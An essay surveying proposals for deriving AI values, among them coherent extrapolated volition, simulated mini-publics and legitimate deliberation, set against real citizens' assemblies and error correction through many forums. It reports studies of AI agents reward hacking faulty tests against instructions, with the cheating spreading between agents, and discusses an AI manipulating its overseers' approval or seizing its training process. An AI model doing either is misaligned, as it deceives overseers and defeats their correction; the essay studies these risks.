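Yudkowsky thought of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as emergency first aid that would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", after which people could make more and more of their decisions by voting directly.

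### Leike's simulated mini-publics

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed something that a small team could build with existing language models. Leike (2023), in *A proposal for importing society's values*, starts from the cost of asking people. A reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and AI models face millions of questions about values, such as how to answer someone who asks about abortion. He would train a language model to imitate deliberation in four steps:

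1. Collect questions on which reasonable people disagree even when they have the same information.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss some of the questions, with AI assistants to help them find facts. Each participant also writes a page or two about their life, politics and moral views.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given that person's description.
4. For a new question, have copies of the model with different backgrounds discuss it, and combine their conclusions into an answer.

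Leike imagines a button beside each of ChatGPT's answers that a user could press to object, starting a simulated mini-public on whether the answer was appropriate. The user could read the discussion or join it, and if the mini-public disagreed with ChatGPT, the user could send the case to human reviewers. Leike estimated that even in 2023 one dollar would pay for dozens of hours of simulated discussion.

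The method of combining the simulated people's conclusions could matter as much as their discussion. They could argue until they reached a compromise, or take an ordinary vote, which tends to override minorities with strong views. Leike also considers quadratic voting, which lets people have more influence on the issues that matter most to them. Each person has a fixed budget of credits, and casting votes on an issue uses the square of their number, so one vote uses 1 credit and three votes use 9. Real voters might secretly trade votes, but the designers could prevent simulated voters from trading. Leike would also rerun discussions with different participants to see whether the answer changed.

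He calls the proposal a concrete step towards CEV, but it extrapolates much less than CEV would. It represents what people value now, and when they change their minds someone has to record new discussions. Moral progress would therefore be no faster than among humans. Making the simulated people smarter might speed it up, but education often changes people's values, and it is hard to say which of those changes to allow.

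Leike acknowledges that the model may reproduce stereotypes and that no person is to blame if a decision is bad. He also notes that the model could simulate people from backgrounds no real participant shares, but nobody could check those simulations against a real person. He does not want to replace democratic decisions, and says people should always take part in the important ones.

### Demski's legitimate deliberation

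Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, puts more emphasis on how people and AI reach a conclusion. *Legitimate Deliberation* distinguishes endorsement from legitimacy. Alice endorses Bob's judgement on a question if she would expect to adopt it once she learned it. For example, if she learned that Bob thought rain was 70 per cent likely, she would think so too. Demski calls reasoning legitimate if people ought to endorse it. An AI that only tried to win endorsement might learn to exploit people's weaknesses.

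Suppose an AI trusts all its future beliefs, and people will train it tomorrow to believe that it should have shut down today. If it can predict this, it will shut down now, which seems very useful. But it could manipulate people into approving of a plan, and then treat their approval as a reason to carry it out. Demski would train it to disregard feedback it had obtained by manipulation or by taking control of the training process.

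He doubts that any simple formula captures legitimate reasoning. His long list of signs of legitimacy includes logical validity, independent arguments for the same conclusion, a democratic procedure, and a chance for the relevant people to object. People and AI would work together to better understand what makes reasoning legitimate. He hopes that a roughly legitimate process would tend to correct its own faults, but grants that missing even a few kinds of manipulation could be catastrophic.

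One commenter replied that legitimacy belongs within CEV's idea of extrapolation. Yudkowsky says that the AI should extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want it to, so the two ideas overlap. But Demski's proposal keeps real people involved while the reasoning continues, whereas under CEV the AI predicts where their reasoning would end. Another commenter objected that people have conflicting ideas of legitimacy too, and that these could lead to different conclusions. This is a serious difficulty for Demski's proposal, because a process cannot correct itself towards a standard its participants disagree on.

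### Tests of simulated publics

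## Proposals to compute AI values by one procedure

The people in the assembly Landemore proposes would need months to reach a view and would then have to get someone to adopt it. Some AI researchers would have a machine do much of the thinking instead. The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) set out as a goal for a future AI far more capable than any human. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people could think much better than they do now, and then act on the answer.

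In Yudkowsky's opening example, Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision and says that Fred's volition is for box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

Most questions can't be answered by supplying a single missing fact. Suppose someone asks Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, how to design an AI. He would need years of education before he could answer, and his answer might depend on how he was educated. But he already has some relevant wishes, such as not wanting a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips. The AI would therefore build a model of Fred's mind and predict where those wishes would lead him.

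### What the AI would extrapolate

Yudkowsky describes CEV as what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. Knowing more covers cases like the diamond, and thinking faster covers conclusions people would reach with another week, or a better brain, to work on a problem.

Becoming more the people we wish we were is harder to define. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts others. The model of Fred's mind shows that he made up this reason and that his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

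Growing up together means that the AI also predicts how people would influence one another, instead of modelling each person separately. Owen and Smith think that people who reason together find reasons none of them had before. CEV partly answers this point because it would also predict the conversation. It is unclear whether a machine could predict such a conversation without in effect holding it. Yudkowsky thinks that nobody could predict social interaction in detail, and would settle for the broad results that are predictable.

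A very detailed prediction also creates a moral problem, because the simulated people might be conscious. Yudkowsky would forbid such detailed predictions and accept a less accurate result. The AI might then predict with 99 per cent confidence that between 78 and 82 per cent of humanity would agree on something, but not what any particular person would say. He admits that this restriction could bias the answers, especially about which simulations are conscious.

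### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far the AI should trust a prediction about what someone would want:

- Spread is unpredictability. If the AI can say only that you have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas has spread.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Someone who would refuse a banana if they had one, and complain if they didn't, has a muddled volition.
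- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would agree as soon as they heard the explanation. At a medium distance they would need long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

Coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions. It depends on how strongly people hold a wish as well as how many hold it, so a clear, strong preference among 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent. Spread, muddle and distance weaken a wish to make something happen more than a wish to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason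 to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

Where people's wishes diverge, the AI should leave their options open. In an example from Yudkowsky's later Arbital article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, nearly everyone might want to stop an AI from turning them into paperclips but disagree about the best pizza topping. The AI should then prevent the paperclips and let people choose their own pizza. If people did not agree even about the paperclips, Yudkowsky would suspect a fault in the method. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict at all, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

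### Factory farming, step by step

Yudkowsky does not work through a disputed question from start to finish, but he discusses the treatment of animals in both texts. One can apply his rules to whether factory farming should continue, with some invented details:

1. The programmers choose whose wishes to extrapolate. Yudkowsky would include all living humans and no animals. People could still decide to protect animals, he argues, whereas including animals from the start would commit everyone to a decision they might later regret.
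2. The AI predicts how each person would change. Take a man who eats bacon every day and believes that pigs feel very little. The AI predicts what he would think if he knew the facts about pigs, had considered the arguments, and could see how much his belief owes to his liking for bacon. It also predicts how he and other people would change one another's minds.
3. It measures how firm the result is. The man might oppose factory farming in most versions of the prediction but not in all of them, which is spread. If he would be horrified by the farms and just as indignant at losing his bacon, his volition is muddled. If one visit to a farm would change his mind, the distance is short.
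4. It combines everyone's wishes. Suppose that out of every 100 people, 60 mildly favour keeping the farms, 10 strongly oppose them and 30 don't care. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but if a mild wish counted as 1 and a strong one as 9, the opponents would win by 90 to 60.
5. It acts on what people agree about. It might close the farms but leave people to choose between beans and meat grown without animals.
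6. The extrapolated people may change the procedure itself. They could, for instance, decide to include chimpanzees in the next round.

Under Yudkowsky's rules, closing the farms needs less agreement than putting everyone on the same diet, because it rules out only a small part of what the future could contain. He expects a result of this kind. In the Arbital article, he says few people would gain much from hurting animals once such a capable AI could give them alternatives, so even a small group that cared strongly should be able to prevent the harm.

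But the fourth step depends heavily on the weights. If a strong wish counted as 5 instead of 9, the farms would survive by 60 to 50. People have no agreed scale for comparing the strength of different people's wishes, so whoever chose the scale might decide the outcome.

A rule that favours strong minorities can also favour cruel ones. Thomas Cederborg pointed this out about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates bargain over a decision. In the model's original form, each delegate has an equal chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and the others value a good future at 1 and that suffering at −100. If the bargaining fails, the others have a 99 per cent chance of the good future and a 1 per cent chance of the suffering, for an average of −0.01. This is slightly worse than getting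 nothing, so the 1 per cent could demand nearly everything in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added in 2023, saying that anyone who could not reliably see the problem was not smart enough to implement CEV.

### The safeguards

Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic", a first procedure whose main purpose is to determine what people would want to replace it with. The replacement could be a better way of extrapolating, a constitution, or no AI at all. The programmers would therefore not have to get everything right the first time, but the first procedure would have to work well enough to determine what should replace it according to people's extrapolated wishes, which is very hard.

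He also rejects having the AI give each person what that person would want, because that procedure could not be rewritten. A collective procedure could rewrite itself into an individual one, but separate individual volitions could not change the rules for how they interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. For similar reasons he leaves out a bill of rights, although he expects people to add one later. He says that if he wrote down ten rights himself, at least three would be wrong.

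Within days of drafting the essay, Yudkowsky also began to doubt his rules about coherence. If every change needed very wide agreement, people might never be able to replace the rule requiring that agreement. He kept the passage in the essay to show that he was still working on the problem.

Yudkowsky also suggests a "last judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would examine the predicted outcome and return a single yes or no before the programmers let the AI act on it. Without this check, a programming mistake could be fatal. But if the judge could veto anything shocking, people today could block moral progress. An American of 1800 who saw the year 2000, for example, might have vetoed it because of interracial marriage. Yudkowsky leaves the question of whether the judge is necessary to later theory.

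He would let the programmers stop the AI but not adjust its answer. If they could keep restarting it until they liked the result, however, they would in effect be choosing the answer. He therefore suggests allowing about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes gives the programmers about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3), while choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits.

The Arbital article adds a check in case most people are selfish even after extrapolation and would, for example, vote to let themselves own artificial people as slaves. The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes and, separately, those of the people who had contributed to the project. It would use the contributors' extrapolated wishes to decide whether to accept the general result. If the result was rejected, the AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes again, leaving out any part of a person that would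 ignore others' welfare if given the power. It would test the new result the same way, and shut down if that was rejected too.

This might prevent a terrible outcome, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has. Yudkowsky replies that fairness does not require people to run a machine they would regret building. His reply is reasonable, though it weakens his claim that the programmers deserve no more say than anyone else.

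Yudkowsky does not recommend CEV for anyone's first advanced AI, even with these safeguards. He would start with an AI that carries out limited tasks, and he suggests that people could agree in advance to attempt CEV later.

### The case for computing the answer

Supporters of CEV value it partly because it does not depend on any faction's present opinions. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers building an AI. They sincerely fear making a mistake and ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist building one. He would refuse to follow the Qur'an, but they could advise him to ask what he would want if he knew more, and to include the rest of the world in case he was badly mistaken. Yudkowsky thinks he should take the same advice himself.

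The Arbital article compares people who disagree about values but can agree on a procedure to two honest scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but can agree on an experiment to measure it. Yudkowsky admits there that it is easier to agree on a method before anyone has seen the result. It is also less clear that people who disagree about values are trying to measure the same thing.

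Supporters also argue that wealth and status would not give anyone more influence. The villagers near the Brazilian mine could attend only a few hearings, while the company's lawyers attended them all. Under CEV, the villagers' wishes would count whether or not they could get to a hearing, speak well or afford a lawyer. However, a reader commenting on the Arbital article points out that counting every living person equally is a disputed choice. A rich woman might want people weighted by their present influence, and someone else might want to include the dead. Equal weight would also sharply reduce the influence of the investors, researchers and officials whose cooperation the project needs.

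The last argument is that centuries of real debate would be expensive, and that a war or a seizure of power could end them early. Over that time, people might also change in ways they would not have approved of beforehand. Yudkowsky gives the example of a civilisation whose members try to modify their own brains and accidentally leave everyone in permanent bliss. He therefore wants an AI to predict only the changes that come from learning facts, considering arguments and understanding oneself better, rather than whatever people will think in a thousand years.

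Researchers can already test parts of Leike's proposal. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke et al., 2026) reports experiments with AI agents that each represent one person. Each agent interviews its person, then argues for their views in a discussion with other agents. A separate model drafts a policy and revises it after each round of discussion.

The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions in which AI agents, acting on behalf of invented people, discussed how to govern swarms of AI agents. The agents had some good ideas, including protection for agents that report another agent's harmful behaviour. But they agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest round allowed. The researchers therefore asked them to divide a budget among four priorities, a task in which they could not all get what they wanted.

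In 5,947 further discussions, again with invented people, they measured how close the final budget came to what each person wanted. A score of 100 meant the two were identical. If someone wanted to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chose 25 for each, the differences would be 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the score would be 80.

People had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers, so simulating the deliberation did not remove the advantages of talking more and being stubborn. The choice of model added another advantage, since agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence and those running on Mistral Large had less. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. It made no significant difference whether an agent argued analytically or with personal stories.

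In the last experiment, 746 Americans each tried three processes in random order. In one, they discussed a budget themselves with four AI agents; in another, an agent represented them; and in the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10 respectively. The researchers report that representation by an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion on a satisfaction questionnaire, and 82 per cent on a measure of fairness. On the ten-point scale, it closed only about half of the gap.

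These results are encouraging for using agents to consult people, but they don't show that a simulated public reaches the same decisions as a real one. Nobody in the study deliberated with another human. When asked to compare the agents with a discussion among humans, participants were evenly divided. Leike thought the most valuable test would compare simulated decisions with those of actual mini-publics, which this study did not do.

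Gudiño and colleagues found in 2024 that language models could predict people's policy choices better than those people's political orientation did. But Taubenfeld and colleagues found that year that language-model agents assigned opposing political positions drifted towards the model's own leanings as they debated. Ashery and colleagues later found that groups of agents could develop biases that no agent showed alone. A model might therefore predict each person's current views quite well but still be wrong about how discussion would change them.

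### Two distinctions

Alignment researchers have considered several other ways to find out what people would value on reflection. People could think for a very long time, or software copies of their brains could do the same thinking faster. An AI could predict what someone would say after a week's thought, so that they could read the answer today and continue thinking from there. People could listen to two AIs argue, or divide a hard question into small parts for AI assistants to answer. These methods differ in where the thinking happens, how closely it resembles human thought, how quickly it produces an answer and whether people can understand that answer.

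Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) differs from a deliberative system in two main ways. In CEV, a machine works out what people would conclude, while in a deliberative system people do the reflecting themselves. CEV also relies on a single procedure, whereas a deliberative system has several partly independent forums that can revise and reject one another's conclusions. These two differences are easy to confuse because CEV and deliberative systems differ in both respects.

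The other combinations are possible too. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) proposes using technology to help real people deliberate, and to gather from them a "will of humanity" to guide the most powerful institutions and AI systems. People would do the reflecting, but one process would produce the result. Anthis and colleagues suggest the reverse, though they have not tested it. In their proposal, committees of AI agents would discuss and revise one another's proposals.

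| | Enacted: people do the reflecting | Computed: a machine works out what they would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| One procedure | A single citizens' assembly whose verdict settles the matter; the "will of humanity" that Konya and colleagues would gather | CEV; one of Leike's simulated mini-publics |
| Many forums | Ireland's assembly, parliamentary committee and referendum on abortion; a long reflection carried out through many institutions | The committees of agents that Anthis and colleagues suggest |

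Some proposals don't fit neatly into one column of the table. CEV's prediction might include billions of people arguing in thousands of simulated forums. CEV still counts as one procedure, because a single calculation combines their views and the last judge can stop the result but not amend it. Leike's objection button connects a simulated forum to human reviewers, and in Demski's proposal people and AI reason together, so both proposals belong partly in each column.

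A simulated mini-public also replaces only one part of a deliberative system. AI companies have funded research that defines democracy in terms of deliberation and random selection, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises this model as incomplete. A perfect simulation of the 99 citizens in Ireland's assembly would have reproduced their votes on abortion, but not the committee that rejected one of their recommendations or the voters who made the final decision.

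## Whether many forums or one procedure corrects errors better

The Irish committee and the Irish voters could each reject what the assembly had recommended. Losing those checks would not matter if a computed procedure always got the right answer. The case for keeping them therefore depends on how mistakes arise and who is able to find them:

1. Any specification of good reflection that people write will contain mistakes.
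2. People can find a mistake only from a standpoint that does not share it.
3. Separate forums supply such standpoints, and a single procedure does not.
4. If someone acts at once on a verdict that nobody can reverse, there is no time to correct it.
5. So people who want to correct mistakes about values should rely on many forums and treat each verdict as provisional.

A verdict about values can be wrong because it rests on a false belief about what pigs feel, or because it comes from a rule that nobody would have accepted if they had seen what it would lead to. Neither error has to be a departure from some moral truth.

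In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib defend democracy in the far future on similar grounds. Elections let people remove bad rulers without bloodshed and reverse bad policies. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, so it matters less that most of them know little about policy.

Goldstein and Salib expect this argument to get stronger with time and the argument from Condorcet's theorem to get weaker. Better technology may make individual predictions so accurate that combining many people's judgements adds very little accuracy. But the future could also go in more directions than ever before, which makes policy more uncertain, and a bad policy could last much longer if, for example, a dictator lived for centuries.

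### Mistakes in the specification

A written specification will almost certainly contain mistakes. Yudkowsky expected mistakes even in his own list of rights, and he added his warning about cruel minorities nineteen years after his first essay on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Suppose a specification involves twenty choices, such as whose wishes to count and how much weight to give strong ones. If the designers had a 95 per cent chance of getting each choice right, independently, they would get all twenty right only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰).

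For some of these choices, it is unclear what getting it right would mean. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. A novel might contain no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turn altruistic readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it may consider it a kind of brainwashing, but would call it an insight after reading it. The designers have to decide whether the idealised altruist reads the book, and they cannot determine this from the facts alone.

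Carlsmith considers several ways to settle such questions. Giving the idealised person all the information may not be enough, because someone who learned the same facts in a different order might end up with different values. Following the person's own views about how to reflect may not be enough either, because people are often torn about that and can be wrong. Asking which procedure the idealised person would choose is circular, and a great many procedures would pass that test, since even someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips could sincerely endorse the brainwashing.

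Idealisation can still rule out some clear mistakes without picking out a single correct set of values. As Carlsmith points out, different procedures might converge, and even if they don't, hardly any plausible version of a person would want to spend their life torturing cats. This gives some support to CEV's rule of acting only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, though the rule depends on how the AI extrapolates them.

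But people have to design forums too. For a citizens' assembly, they decide who may enter the lottery, which experts the assembly hears and how large a majority it needs, and they will get some of this wrong. Since people make design mistakes under either arrangement, any advantage of having many forums has to come from what happens after a mistake is made.

### What a procedure can check for itself

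Finding a mistake does not always require a different standpoint. People sometimes find their own mistakes without outside help, as an accountant does when two totals do not match. A computed procedure is unusually easy to check this way because its designers can run it again.

The designers could run the extrapolation on factory farming a thousand times, sometimes showing people the inside of a slaughterhouse first and sometimes starting with the cost of food. If 600 runs came out for closing the farms and 400 for keeping them open, the designers would learn that the answer depended on an arbitrary setting. A country cannot rerun a debate this way. Ireland held its abortion debate once, and nobody can find out whether it would have ended differently if the witnesses had spoken in another order.

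However, rerunning a procedure tests only the settings that the designers thought to vary. If every run counted the wishes of humans and ignored those of animals, all thousand runs might agree and all be wrong for the same reason. Their agreement would make the designers overconfident.

A procedure that can revise itself has a similar problem. CEV would let the extrapolated people replace its rules, but if the AI predicted people's wishes badly, it would also predict badly which new rules they wanted. Democracies can also change their own rules, including their voting systems and constitutions, which Goldstein and Salib count among their strengths. But democracies do not always correct their errors this way. The men of Appenzell Innerrhoden, a small Swiss canton, used to make its laws in an open-air assembly. They could have admitted women at any annual meeting, but in April 1990 they again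 voted not to. That November the Federal Supreme Court ordered the canton to give women the vote.

The assembly was a single forum with full power to correct itself, but the men who would have had to make the correction saw no mistake. The court could correct the mistake because its judges did not share the men's view and had authority over them. More accurately, then, a check will miss any mistake that also distorts the check. A computed procedure can catch many errors by itself, but not those in its own standard for recognising errors.

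### Blind spots and blocked corrections

For more than a century, most of its democratic history, Switzerland let only men vote in national elections, and its many forums did not correct this. In 1959, male voters rejected votes for women by about two to one. Switzerland's parliament was one of Steiner's examples of a system that encourages good deliberation, but the country's official forums shared an error, as did the invented forums that relied on the same faulty flood map.

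The correction came partly through separate forums. On the day of the 1959 vote, the men of Vaud gave women the vote in that canton's own elections, and Neuchâtel and Geneva had followed by 1960. Men in other cantons could now see what happened when women voted. In 1971, Swiss men approved votes for women nationally by about two to one, roughly the margin by which they had rejected them in 1959. It is hard to say how much the three cantons' example contributed, since attitudes were changing across Europe, but a country with a single forum for the question would have had no such example.

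The case also shows a limit to Goldstein and Salib's argument. Many women had noticed long before 1959 that things were going badly, but they could not vote anyone out. Elections correct harm to voters much more reliably than harm to people without a vote, and powerful groups may have good reason to deny them one. Animals and people not yet born are always in this position, so they depend entirely on others to notice and care about the harm done to them.

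A supporter of CEV could fairly reply that it would have counted women's wishes from the beginning, but that depends on its programmers having included women. Programmers appointed by the Swiss state of 1848 might well have extrapolated only men's wishes. A computed procedure keeps the blind spots of the people who set it up, although it avoids those of later voters and officials.

### Whether many AI models give independent checks

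A computed procedure might get its different standpoints from different AI models, as in the committees of agents that Anthis and colleagues suggest. This would help only if the models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, they did so 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent for random choice.

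Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers tempt almost anyone, and the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the results give no evidence that models become more independent as they improve.

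Kim and colleagues also tested what shared errors do when one model's answers are used to check another's. Mistakes that both models made were marked as correct, which inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one used as the key. In a simulated job market, twenty employers each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants received no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) if the rankings had been independent. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom any careful employer would have rejected. But twenty AI forums could all reject a sound objection for the same mistaken reason, and so could twenty human forums if their members all took advice from similar models.

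Models can also lose their independence by reading one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. The agents had instructions to stop and report any task they could not complete, and not to write code just to pass the test. In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated by writing such code. Among agents that could see that a teammate's cheat had passed the automated check, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

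The fault was in the check itself, so the experiment is a fair small-scale model of a mistaken specification. Catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the rejected work cheated anyway. In networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Vaid also cites a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents reported a cheat to the group but could not stop it, much as the residents of Flint could complain about their water but not change the supply.

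Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, was an exception. It never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A differently trained model can therefore catch errors that the others copy. Replacing the agent also reduced cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70 per cent of new problems in the same conversation, but the rate fell to 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, close to the 32 per cent among agents that had seen no cheat.

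Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, all of them concerned programming, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. We cannot infer from them how a committee of models would discuss factory farming. But together with the study of shared errors, they suggest that adding copies of a model, or closely related models, provides few real checks. Designers who wanted independent checks would have to choose models that make different errors and have each reach its conclusions before seeing the others'.

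### Why mathematics can rely on a checker

In mathematics, a formal proof is a better check than a second opinion. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing formal proofs.

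Nobody could have read 17 million lines carefully in a day, but people could check the proof with software instead. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, reports that dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Several independent programs then checked the proof and accepted it. One of them took less than half an hour, according to Sutherland's log of the checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

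The case for using several proof checkers is a version of the argument for many forums, since a bug in one checker would hopefully not be in another (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). During 2026, however, AI models became very good at finding bugs, and people found a number of them in Lean's core and in other checkers. Breitner thought the real solution was a checker with a proof of its own correctness, and wrote one. Given the usual foundations of mathematics, it cannot accept a false proof.

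Proof checking is an exception to the argument for many forums, because one procedure that people have proved correct is better than any number that only seem reliable. People can prove a proof checker correct because logic defines exactly what a valid proof is. They have no comparable definition of good reflection. A program could check whether a set of moral principles is consistent, but many consistent sets are terrible.

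Even the Riemann proof depended on human judgement at one point, because no program could tell whether the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had to read it and agree that it did, and they had a precise conjecture to compare it with. For values, people disagree about what the procedure should aim at, and a perfect checker would only confirm that the machine had followed its instructions.

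Mistakes also occur where there is no checker. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with some code in Lean, a proof checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that three of the papers without code have since been retracted because of a sign error. A computed verdict about values would also have no checker, and people would disagree about what counts as an error in it.

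### Disagreement that is not a mistake

Some disagreements may contain no error. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that a society has a deep, hidden objective that everyone's better self would endorse, and that people disagree only because they misunderstand something. They cite Yudkowsky's 2004 essay as an example of this idea. They argue that societies contain a lot of conflict over values "that cannot be argued away", and that people can live together because they have ways of resolving it.

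In a village, some people may want the church bells to ring at seven on Sunday mornings while others want to sleep, even if both sides know all the facts and understand each other perfectly. The council can settle the conflict by choosing nine o'clock, without anyone having corrected a mistake. If most conflicts over values are like this, a procedure designed to find a shared answer will either find very little or impose one group's values on the rest.

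Leibo and colleagues offer a theory but don't count how many disagreements would survive full information. Yudkowsky also allows for such disagreements, since under CEV the AI would let people choose their own pizza. The two views differ most over questions that people can't each decide for themselves, such as whether a village's bells ring at seven or whether a country closes its factory farms.

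If there is no shared answer, part of the case for many forums is weaker too, because a new verdict may show only that a different group has won rather than that an error was corrected. In such cases, forums offer a settlement that people can live with and reopen later. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the shared norms that keep the peace can also keep bad behaviour in place. The rule that only men could vote was one such norm. Someone therefore still has to ask whether a stable settlement is also fair, and the people it favours are poorly placed to do so.

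### Time to correct a verdict

The danger of acting on a verdict at once comes more from haste than from computation. Programmers could wait fifty years after running CEV before letting the AI act on the answer, while a government can start a war overnight. CEV's last judge and its limit of about three attempts would slow the process a little, but once the AI had acted, people could correct its mistakes only if the resulting arrangement allowed them to.

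The timing of a correction made a large difference in Vaid's experiments. When an honest agent warned its teammates about the faulty test before the system had accepted any cheat, 20 per cent of them went on to cheat, compared with 82 per cent when the same warning came after it had accepted one. A line in the record saying that an audit had overturned the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. People are not AI agents, but institutions also find it harder to abandon a decision once others have built on it.

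Waiting is also dangerous because somebody else may act first. Writers on the long-term future worry about lock-in, in which one set of values gains such lasting control that nobody can change it. Goldstein and Salib answer that the best-known technical argument for this risk, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in 2022, assumes a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power. No such institution has ever existed. Regular elections, the separation of powers and individual rights are meant to prevent one, so a system of many forums would reduce the risk of lock-in, though it would also be exposed to it.

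This is a good reason not to treat lock-in as inevitable, but history is a weak guide because no government has yet had AI that could replace its soldiers and officials. Goldstein and Salib also think lock-in would matter less than others fear, since markets can satisfy people's preferences whether or not their values improve. They admit that lock-in would be more worrying if a good life depends on particular goods, such as friendship or art, and not only on people getting what they want. Their argument about dominance also counts against CEV, because an AI able to implement CEV's results worldwide would itself be a dominant institution.

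The world would also change during a long debate. Goldstein and Salib point out that an economy growing at 3 per cent a year becomes roughly 360 times larger in two centuries. A society that wanted to finish reflecting before its economy changed that much would have to prevent the growth, which would take a great deal of power over people who wanted to get on with their lives. If it let the growth happen, people would make irreversible decisions, such as who owns what in space, while the debate continued.

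The choice between many forums and one procedure depends partly on how likely bad values are to be locked in before the debate ends. As an invented example, suppose a debate through many forums lasts two hundred years, and in each decade there is a 2 per cent chance that some group locks in bad values. The chance of lock-in over the whole period is about 33 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁰). If the debate also reaches a bad conclusion 10 per cent of the time when nobody interrupts it, it fails in about 40 per cent of cases. A computed procedure that acted at once and went badly wrong 30 per cent of the time would be better. But if the risk of lock-in were 0.5 per cent per decade, the debate would fail in only about 19 per cent of cases and would be better than the procedure.

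Nobody knows any of these figures, and the chance that a computed procedure would go wrong is the least known because there is no checker to measure it with. Still, the example suggests that at the higher risk of lock-in, supporters of many forums would do more good by preventing anyone from seizing control than by perfecting the discussion. At that risk, even a debate that never reached a bad conclusion would fail a third of the time.

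## Whether a computed verdict could bind people who disagree

In those figures, a computed procedure succeeds whenever it gets the right answer, but people might still refuse to accept that answer. Suppose an accurate procedure concludes that it is wrong to breed animals as pets, and that existing cats and dogs should live out their lives but nobody should replace them. Nine people in ten, many of them dog owners, are astonished.

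Goldstein and Salib describe a dilemma that would arise if society handed the long reflection to an artificial superintelligence, which might do the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in an hour. If its conclusions are very different from what people believe, society could force everyone to obey them, which is illiberal. Or the AI could defend its proposals in public like anyone else, with no special power to carry them out. Goldstein and Salib doubt this would have much effect, because the AI might struggle to convince people of such unfamiliar ideals.

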